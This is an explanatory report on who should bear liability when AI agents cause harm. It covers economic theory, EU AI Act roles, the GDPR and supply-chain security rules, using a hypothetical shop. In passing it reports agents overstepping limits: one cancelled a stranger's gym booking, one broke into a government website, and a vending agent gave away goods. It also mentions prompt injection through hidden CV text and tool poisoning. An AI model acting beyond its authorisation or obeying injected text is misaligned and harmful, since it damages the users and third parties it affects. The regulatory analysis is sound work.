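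Free riding can even make an extra safeguard harmful. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backup can be less reliable if the people in it rely on each other. Suppose one Larkfield employee misses 5% of bad refunds. If two employees review each refund and stay equally careful, together they should miss 0.25%. But if each assumes the other will catch mistakes and starts missing 30%, together they miss 9%.

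When safety depends on the parties' total effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest link, he finds that making a party pay regardless of fault generally isn't enough, and that courts need to set a standard of care for each party. For AI agents, this supports giving the main duty to whoever can best improve a chain of checks, and holding every provider whose assistant can connect to a minimum standard.

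A court's decision about which party should have prevented the harm may come too late to help. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either party could prevent when neither knows the other's costs. Each party's care also reduces the other's risk of liability, so both do too little. A fine for omitting a required precaution avoids this problem because it applies even if no accident happens. They assume an ideal regulator and acknowledge that they ignore problems such as industry influence over the rules. But Larkfield faces the same basic difficulty because it can't see how much its supplier's model developer spent on safety and has to guess which of them a court would blame.

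### Who should bear the main duty

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that **developers** can prevent harm at the lowest cost. They choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost of safety across customers through prices. Complex models are also hard for anyone else to inspect or repair. Herbosch would hold users responsible to the extent that they can make informed decisions, as when a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. He also warns that imposing liability too readily could discourage useful products.

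The coverage arithmetic supports Herbosch where a few developers can prevent harm across a million systems, but not on ownership checks, which depend on records the developer can't see. He also uses "developer" for whoever builds the AI agent or system, so the term can cover two parties in Larkfield's chain. A model developer can make its model more cautious, but the agent provider decides whether the agent can issue a €6,000 refund without asking anyone.

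*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, would hold deployers fully responsible, regardless of fault. The post argues that regulation works best when the single party most able to prevent harm is responsible for all of it. It defines the deployer as whoever runs the model. Google would be liable for the open-weight model Kimi running on Google's machines, but Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when Anthropic ran it on Google's hardware. Under that rule, the developer that runs Larkfield's rented model would probably be liable for the support agent, even though Larkfield wrote the agent's instructions and chose its permissions.

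No-fault liability has an advantage over negligence rules. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so Shavell expects it to do too much of a risky activity. A company that had to pay for every accident would also consider running fewer agents. One commenter on the post adds that negligence rules may discourage companies from looking for risks, because what they find could later count against them.

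But the proposal conflicts with Shavell's example of shared care. If the deployer always paid in full, Larkfield could neglect its own checks without paying for the harm, so the rule would need an exception for careless owners. The post also extends the idea to criminal liability, which several commenters rejected. One argued that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the victim's medical bills but shouldn't be punished as if he had bitten the victim himself.

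The argument for making **system owners** prevent harm is that the ownership check works for every model. Under Burgess's rule, whoever is free to refuse a request is responsible for accepting it, which would give system owners a heavy duty. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting agents use online accounts, proposes a narrower duty. The platform that an agent connects to would be responsible for negligence in authentication or interface security. Agent providers would be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised, and account holders for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings.

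*Delegation Rights* would also hold platforms responsible for arbitrarily shutting out certified agents. This matters because an owner facing too much liability can easily reduce it by blocking every outside agent. Larkfield would then be safe from Ines's assistant, but Ines would lose a useful service and the shop might lose sales. The paper presents its division of duties as one possibility, since its economic model doesn't identify a single best rule.

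*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes letting an AI company and its business customers divide responsibility for foreseeable harms by contract. An AI company might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. This suits Larkfield and its bookkeeping supplier, because they know their own costs and can agree on who should take each precaution. The essay suggests that contracts could also provide compensation for bystanders, in exchange for shielding AI companies from other claims. A reader replied that the central question is what a negligent developer owes to an injured person with whom it has no contract. The stranger on the gym's waiting list was in that position, with no part in any agreement between Andrew and the companies behind his agent.

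## What EU law asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by each company's role in supplying or using AI, not by who could prevent a particular harm most cheaply. Its heaviest duties apply only to AI with certain purposes, which do not include refunding lamps. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, predates today's agents but comes closer to requiring the ownership check that the gym's booking software lacked.

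### Three roles, and an owner without one

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products, while an AI system is the working product. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, rather than forming a separate legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects. A different company may be responsible for each.

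A company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is the model's provider. A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, is the system's provider if it supplies the system or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

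| | Owner's own agent | Vendor's agent | Customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The developer Larkfield rents from | The vendor's model developer | The assistant's model developer |
| Provider of the AI system | Larkfield | The bookkeeping vendor | The assistant's provider |
| Deployer | Larkfield | Larkfield | Nobody, if the customer is a private shopper |
| Larkfield's role | Provider and deployer | Deployer | None |

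Larkfield is the provider of its support agent because it built the agent around a rented model. If it had bought a finished agent, it would be only the deployer.

In the third arrangement, Larkfield owns the database on which the shopper's assistant acts, but it neither develops nor uses the assistant. The Act has no role for such an owner. Larkfield's refund server isn't an AI system, because it applies fixed rules. So even if the assistant had to meet every requirement in the Act, the Act wouldn't require Larkfield to check whose order the assistant was trying to refund.

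The gym case would have looked similar in the EU. Andrew was booking classes for himself, so he would not have been a deployer under the AI Act. The gym and its software company had neither built nor used the agent. OpenClaw is open source, which would free its makers from most of the Act unless the agent counted as high-risk. That would leave Anthropic, the model's developer, as the only party with substantial duties, and it had no access to the booking software.

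An owner without a role can still complain to the authorities under Article 85 if it believes someone else has broken the Act. Unlike a private customer, a hotel that sends a purchasing agent to buy 40 lamps from Larkfield is a deployer.

### Why a refund agent is usually not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Alternatively, it may have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

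Nannini and colleagues sorted common business agents by the rules they trigger. Four of their nine categories show where the line falls.

| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, issues refunds | Only if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
| Accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Only if it judges creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Not for those actions alone |
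| Recruitment | Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |

The Act classifies an agent by its purpose, not by how much it can change in a business's systems. An agent that ranks ten CVs is high-risk even if it can't alter any records, while a customer service agent is not, even if it has permission to delete Larkfield's entire customer database. Legislators were mainly concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act's list of high-risk uses is a poor guide to which agents could do a shop the most damage.

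A small change of purpose can make an agent high-risk. Suppose Larkfield introduces payment by instalments and lets its support agent decide which shoppers are creditworthy. The agent would then have a purpose on the high-risk list, even if its model, tools and database stayed the same.

Providers classify their own systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system with a listed purpose as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for somebody else's assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule the classification.

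General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. A company that sells an assistant "for any office task" might therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements even if most customers use it for low-risk tasks such as ordering stationery.

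According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines treat a decision-making system and the agents that feed it as one system. A vendor could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026, extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need good reasons.

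A few rules still apply to an agent that isn't high-risk. The Act bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, providers of agents that talk to people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Providers and deployers must also help their staff learn about AI, although since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Ines would learn that Larkfield's support agent is a machine, but none of these rules would stop it from refunding her neighbour's order.

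### What model developers must do

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. It must also give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Larkfield is entitled to this information for its support agent because it is the provider of that system. For the bookkeeping agent, the vendor is entitled to it instead. Larkfield also cannot demand it for shoppers' assistants. These last two are the arrangements in which Larkfield knows least about the model.

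Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Nannini and colleagues give the threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The Commission can also designate other models, and can take their autonomy and use of tools into account. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

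These duties are useful to owners who have no other connection to the developer. They could make it less likely that an agent breaks into a government website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Article 55 covers harms far larger than a wrong €60 refund, although better training may reduce both break-ins and wrong refunds.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers agents' autonomous abilities and tools. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies, because only official "harmonised" standards can do that. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

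The code also requires developers that sign it to decide who inside the company handles systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. However, the code does not divide the work of preventing a wrong refund between the developer and Larkfield.

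Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers, including with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What changes when an agent is high-risk

Suppose Larkfield buys an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and Larkfield is its deployer.

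| Article | Who must act | Duty | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for ways it could reject qualified people |
| 10 | Provider | Use suitable data | Check whether past hiring data reflects discrimination |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs | Record each ranking |
| 14 | Provider | Make human oversight possible | Let a manager question and overrule a ranking |
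| 15 | Provider | Ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist a CV with hidden text that tells the agent to rank it first |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | Have a trained manager review rankings, and report serious problems |

Article 15 covers prompt injection in substance, because it requires a system to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behavior. Nannini and colleagues argue that this means enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model, for example by giving the agent no permission to open salary records.

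The vendor can't set permissions in Larkfield's staff database, but it can write instructions for use that tell Larkfield to connect the agent through a read-only account. Article 26 then requires Larkfield to follow them. The Act can therefore affect the connected business system indirectly, but only if the system's owner is also the deployer and the vendor included the instruction.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If the vendor runs the host, the vendor holds the records that show why the agent ranked somebody last. Larkfield should agree on access to those records in its contract with the vendor.

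None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
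|---|---|---|
| Purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so vendors have to prepare for most of the requirements without an official technical standard.

### When a customer becomes a provider

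Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, a company can take on a provider's duties for an AI system it did not build. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, if Larkfield used its bookkeeping agent to judge which self-employed decorators deserve credit, Larkfield would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Articles 9 to 15. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system. A shop with one part-time programmer could hardly meet those duties alone, so Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help.

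The original Act already contained this duty to cooperate, and the 2026 amendments made it more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. It can also be fined for refusing.

The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly told customers not to turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the law does not specify what form this restriction must take or whether the provider must also enforce it technically. If the bookkeeping vendor's terms contain a clear ban, Larkfield could have a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's documents. A shop should therefore read those terms before giving an agent a new job.

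Schnurr also finds no direct duty in the Act for a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor that serves thousands of customers over the internet may therefore never learn that one of them is using its bookkeeping agent to judge credit.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If the recruitment vendor buys a commercial connector for reading calendars, it needs such an agreement with the connector's maker.

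Public tools and components under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, so MCP's maintainers don't have to sign agreements with everyone who uses the protocol's official software kits. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a vendor that builds its recruitment agent on a downloaded open-weight model still seems to need an agreement with the model's developer, which may not know that the vendor exists.

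The scope of "supplies" is also unclear. The rule plainly covers a calendar tool that the vendor builds into its agent. But if an agent finds a public server by itself and uses it once, calling the server's owner a supplier would stretch the word. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

Fines for breaching Article 25(2) or 25(4) can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

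### Does a model swap restart the process?

A provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before it sells a high-risk system. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

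Larkfield's support agent isn't high-risk under the Act, so it has had no conformity assessment that changing its model could invalidate. If Larkfield switched to a cheaper model, the Act would not require it to test whether that model made more harmful tool calls.

Schnurr discusses a vendor that replaces a recruitment system's general-purpose model with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. In his analysis, what EU law then requires of the vendor depends largely on whether it planned for the change in its first assessment. A vendor can therefore prepare for swaps, but it needs to set limits that a new model must stay within.

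Suppose the recruitment vendor's plan allows a replacement model on four conditions, with figures invented for illustration:

- On 1,000 past applications, the agent agrees with a panel of recruiters at least 90% of the time.
- The shares of men and women it shortlists differ by no more than 3 percentage points.
- Hidden instructions in CVs change its ranking in none of 300 tests.
- It gets no new tools or permissions.

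One new model scores 92% on agreement, has a gap of 2 points and passes the other tests, so the vendor can install it under the plan. A second model is more accurate overall, at 96%, but has a gap of 7 points. It falls outside the plan and probably affects compliance, so the vendor would need a new assessment before using it.

Article 43(4) has an exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, but a model swap isn't learning in that sense. A plan like this one has a better basis in the definition of "substantial modification", which covers only changes not foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

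The vendor has a reason to write a broad plan. Among the systems on the Annex III list, outside bodies assess only biometric ones. Other providers assess themselves, so the recruitment vendor would set the limits, run the tests and decide whether the new model passed. But a plan that allowed "any suitable model" would be weak evidence that the vendor had foreseen a particular model's effects.

The same swap can have different consequences depending on who makes it.

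| Change to the recruitment agent | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a model that meets the plan's limits | No new assessment |
| The vendor installs a model that fails one of them | The vendor needs a new assessment |
| Larkfield selects another model that the vendor has tested and offers as a setting | No new assessment |
| Larkfield connects an untested model of its own | Larkfield probably becomes the provider and needs a new assessment |
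| Larkfield uses the agent to choose existing staff for promotion | Larkfield probably becomes the provider, even with the same model |
| The model's developer changes the model without changing its name | Unclear, especially as to who made the modification |

The last case is the most difficult because the vendor may not know that anything has changed. It can use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to require advance notice of changes, or pay for a fixed version of the model.

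When a modified product needs a new assessment, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. For example, if a new model changes the rankings but not how the agent stores its logs, the vendor can reuse its tests of the logs.

Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and such companies would benefit from a lenient rule. But to prevent abuse, he also suggests that the provider periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. This check matters if the provider compares each model only with the one before it. Ten swaps that each lose one percentage point of accuracy would take an agent from 95% to 85% without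 any single change looking serious.

A swap can also disrupt systems that nobody has touched. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor updates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery. The update follows the vendor's plan and improves the scores for elderly patients. But another vendor's tool uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery, and it may work less well after the update. It is unclear whether either vendor has made a substantial modification, even if the hospital's combined system has become less safe.

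Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If replacing the model counts as such a change, a recruitment vendor could avoid the Act by launching before the postponed deadline of 2 December 2027 and never replacing the model. Its customers would then miss safety improvements like the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

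Unlike replacing a model, substantially retraining somebody else's general-purpose model may make a company the provider of a new model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's test is whether the retraining uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million words or word fragments from Larkfield's old chats would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/500,000 of that threshold. A company that reaches the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

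### Data protection applies whichever model connects

The GDPR assigns duties according to who controls personal data. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Larkfield is the controller of its customers' order records in all three arrangements, including the one where it has no role under the AI Act. The 2026 amendments leave the GDPR's rules in place, with limited exceptions, such as for using sensitive data to detect bias.

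Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. This resembles the Hand formula, except that harm to customers counts even if the shop would lose nothing. The article doesn't mention AI agents or ownership checks. But a shop that lets any logged-in customer open anyone's order would struggle to show that its security is appropriate, since checking who owns an order costs little and is a well-known measure.

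Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes unauthorised changes to data as well as leaks. If a shopper's assistant cancels order 4418, which belongs to Ines's neighbour, Larkfield has probably suffered a breach. Larkfield must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. Larkfield could not defend itself simply by blaming the assistant's model.

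The gym case fits these rules better than it fits the AI Act. Had it happened in the EU, the gym would have been the controller and its software company the processor. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Article 32 gives the processor its own duty of security. The software company would have had to build suitable checks, and the gym would have had to choose a company that did. This is close to the division that the cost comparison supported.

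The processor rules also give an owner some warning of a model swap. When Larkfield's bookkeeping vendor sends order data to a model on a developer's machines, the vendor is Larkfield's processor and the developer is normally a sub-processor. Under Article 28, the vendor needs Larkfield's authorisation to use a sub-processor. If Larkfield has given general authorisation, the vendor must still tell Larkfield about any new sub-processor so that Larkfield can object.

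Larkfield would therefore hear if the vendor moved from one developer's service to another's. It would not necessarily hear about a new version from the same developer, because the same company would still handle the data. Nor would it hear if the vendor began running an open-weight model on its existing machines. The GDPR regulates how data is handled, so it may not require notice of a model swap that completely changes the agent's behaviour.

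When a shopper such as Ines uses her own assistant, its provider works for her, not for Larkfield, so it isn't Larkfield's processor and needs no contract with the shop. Larkfield can give the assistant Ines's own order details at her request, but it remains responsible for making sure that she authorised the request and that the assistant gets nobody else's details.

The GDPR also protects only personal data. If an agent refunds Ines €60 twice, Larkfield loses money, but nobody has gained access to a stranger's records. If an agent deletes the shop's list of lamp prices, the deletion doesn't affect any customer's data. Larkfield has commercial reasons to prevent both mistakes, but the GDPR doesn't oblige it to.

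### Do the Act's roles fit agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins its criticism of the Act with the example of an AI agent running a vending machine. Anthropic had its Claude model run one in its office, and the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pushed for them. An improved version later ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not on the Annex III list, so most of the Act's safety requirements would not have applied.

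According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act makes three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. Larkfield's arrangements partly support all three criticisms. A shopper's assistant can connect to a new shop every day, its provider can swap the model overnight, and the owner of a record that the assistant changes may have no role under the Act.

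They also doubt that accuracy, consistency and robustness are good measures of an agent's performance. One difficulty is that errors accumulate over long tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. A vendor could truthfully report 99% accuracy per step for an agent that makes a mistake in about two out of five such tasks.

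Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that the Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities generally supervise the rest. A vendor that replaced its own model with a rented one could therefore move from one supervisor to another, though its customers would see the same product. Larkfield might need to complain to the AI Office about a shopper's assistant, to a national authority about its bookkeeping agent, and to a data protection authority about either.

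Nannini and colleagues are less critical of the Act's basic design. They argue that legislators deliberately regulated AI systems by function so that the law would not need a new definition for each new kind of software. They think the Act already addresses agents in principle, and that the harder problem is turning its requirements into engineering practice. They advise providers to start with a complete list of the external actions an agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

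They nevertheless conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. Such drift can happen without a model swap, for example as the agent accumulates memories of earlier jobs. A recruitment agent that learns from each manager's choices could therefore fail this test even if the vendor never changes the model. The recommended list would help with Larkfield's support agent, whose few tools the shop chose itself. It would help less with a personal assistant that finds new services as it works, because its provider can't list them in advance.

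The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions already cover agents, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Its AI Office is monitoring developments and has sought outside help with testing agents' safety and security. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, so the disagreement is about whether the resulting duties are adequate. For Larkfield, better rules on providers could make a shopper's assistant less likely to request the wrong refund, but they would not add the missing check to a server whose owner the Act doesn't regulate.

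## What software supply-chain security rules add

Most software contains parts that its seller didn't write, and a fault in one part can reach everyone who uses the product. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Those customers had followed standard security advice by installing an update from a known supplier. Few customers can inspect the software they install, so supply-chain rules place most of the duties on the companies that write and assemble it.

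An agent is also made of parts. Larkfield's bookkeeping agent combines one developer's model, the vendor's software, a third party's tool server, and the tool descriptions the server sends to the model. In ordinary software, a function's description is only documentation, but in an agent, tool poisoning can make a tool's description a harmful part.

### Bad parts in real agents

In September 2025 the security company Koi found malicious code in postmark-mcp, a free MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Someone unconnected with Postmark had copied Postmark's own server and published fifteen versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi's scanning software detected the change in the package's behaviour.

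The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of these led to real use, so its estimate of 300 affected organisations is little more than a guess. The author withdrew the package, but installed copies kept working.

Suppose Larkfield's support agent had used this server to confirm refunds. The model would have written the right email to Ines, and the server would have sent a stranger a copy with her name and order. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have prevented the leak, but neither a better model nor Larkfield's refund rules would have helped, because the email and the refund were both correct.

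Downloaded models can also carry malicious code. The law firm CMS describes about 100 models on a large public repository that ran such code when loaded, giving attackers remote access. The repository's scanning partner reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, though one model can produce several findings and a suspicious finding may be harmless. The scanners also miss some attacks, including one that avoided detection by using an unusual compression format.

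Many public tool servers lack basic controls. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools without a login. If those 119 were a random sample, then with 95% confidence, at most about 2.5% of the 1,862 servers required a login to see the list. Showing a list is less dangerous than letting strangers use the tools, and some of the servers may have been experiments.

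Later that year another security company, Astrix, studied the code of about 5,200 servers. It found that 88% needed credentials, but 53% relied on long-lived keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, the basis of MCP's own login procedure. Both companies sell security products, and both surveys predate the 2026 version of MCP.

Server directories filter out little malicious code, as OX Security's test with a malicious server showed. MCP's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that publishers control the names they use. This makes it harder to pose as Postmark, but the registry leaves code scanning to package hosting sites and other directories.

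### What the standard precautions would have caught

Software companies have five main precautions against bad components. The email server is a hard test of these precautions because its own publisher was the attacker.

| Precaution | Who must act | Effect on the altered email server |
|---|---|---|
| Component list, or software bill of materials (SBOM) | Whoever assembles the product | Shows which products contain version 1.0.16, once somebody knows it is malicious |
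| Signed and traceable releases | Whoever publishes the part | None, because the usual publisher released the bad version |
| Secure development practices | Companies that write software | A review of each new version could catch the added line |
| Secure defaults | Companies that write software | Agent software that doesn't update its parts automatically stays on version 1.0.15 |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | The finder and the publisher | Little, because a private report would only warn the attacker |

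A signature proves that a file came from the holder of a key and that nobody has altered it since. SolarWinds unknowingly signed a malicious update because attackers had broken into the system that built it. A traceable release also records which source code and build system produced the file, so an investigator can check whether the file matches its source. That check might have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but not the line added to postmark-mcp, because that line was part of the publisher's own code.

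NIST's Secure Software Development Framework of 2022 covers preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, writing secure software and responding to flaws. A 2024 supplement extends it to AI and addresses model developers, companies that build systems on their models, and buyers. These groups roughly match the model developer, the agent provider and the system owner. Neither document binds anyone unless a law or contract refers to it.

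In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began its "secure by design" programme, which urges software makers to ship products with safe settings by default. In 2024, the agency invited them to sign a voluntary pledge with seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords. For Larkfield's bookkeeping agent, a secure default would be a refund tool that stays off until the shop turns it on.

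### America's attempt to shift the burden

The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy argued that individuals and small businesses carried too much of the security burden, and that responsibility should move to those best able to prevent harm. This is close to the economists' idea of the cheapest cost avoider. The strategy proposed a law to stop software makers from using contracts to escape all liability, with protection for companies that followed good development practices. It also opposed placing responsibility on the open-source developer of a component that someone else builds into a commercial product. On that reasoning, if a free connector in the agent from Larkfield's bookkeeping vendor is faulty, the vendor should be responsible rather than the volunteer who wrote the connector.

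Congress has not passed such a law. The government used its buying power instead. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to get suppliers to state that they followed NIST's practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to prepare rules requiring evidence for those statements, but President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. The budget office withdrew the 2022 requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what assurance it needs. A federal agency can still insist on a component list or a review of development practices, but Larkfield buys too little software to do so.

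### What the EU requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under its own name. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, design products to deal with them, and list the components. They must also fix flaws throughout a support period. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), this period is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

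Suppose the bookkeeping vendor sells its agent as a program that Larkfield installs. The vendor then has to exercise due diligence over every part it builds in, including a free connector. The Act's introduction suggests four kinds of check, and a manufacturer should use one or more of them, depending on the risk. Applied to the altered email server, they differ greatly in value:

- **Look for a CE marking**, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. A free package from an individual would not have one.
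- **Check that the part receives regular updates.** This would have been reassuring and wrong, because the malicious line arrived in an update.
- **Search public databases of known flaws.** The vendor would have found nothing until Koi published its discovery.
- **Run extra security tests.** Sending one email through each version and comparing the recipients would have exposed the hidden copy.

A vendor that did only the easiest checks would have missed the attack. It would also struggle to justify that choice, because a component that handles all of a customer's outgoing email carries an obvious risk.

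The component list must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the parts the manufacturer itself chose, according to an excerpt of the Act's annexes on cyberresilienceact.eu. The vendor's list would include the connector but might omit packages inside it.

According to Orrick, a manufacturer that builds an open-source part into its product does not become responsible for that part's compliance with the Act. The manufacturer is still responsible for its finished product, so the bookkeeping vendor could not defend an insecure agent by blaming the connector's author. The author has no duties under the Act if he is an individual who shares the connector without making money from it. A website that only hosts the connector normally has no duties either.

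This leaves a gap for firms that assemble their own agents. If Larkfield downloads a free email server and connects it to its support agent, the Act may not treat anyone as the manufacturer of that server. Larkfield isn't selling the combination, so the Act doesn't require it to check the parts. It would get more protection from buying a finished agent.

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day (2026). A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer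 must report a flaw in somebody else's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Even if no report is required, the manufacturer must deal with the flaw and tell the component's maintainer if the maintainer doesn't already know.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) points out that a flaw counts as "actively exploited" under the Act only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list exploited a real flaw, but Andrew had no malicious intent, and it would be odd to attribute any to the agent. The cancellation would probably not have counted as a severe incident either. The booking company might therefore not have had to report anything, even though any member's agent could have done the same thing the next day.

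### Are hosted models and booking systems covered?

The Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. Under guidance that the European Commission approved in July 2026, it generally does not cover software that runs elsewhere and that users only access through a browser. But a remote service counts as part of an installed product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer either designed the service or had it made to order.

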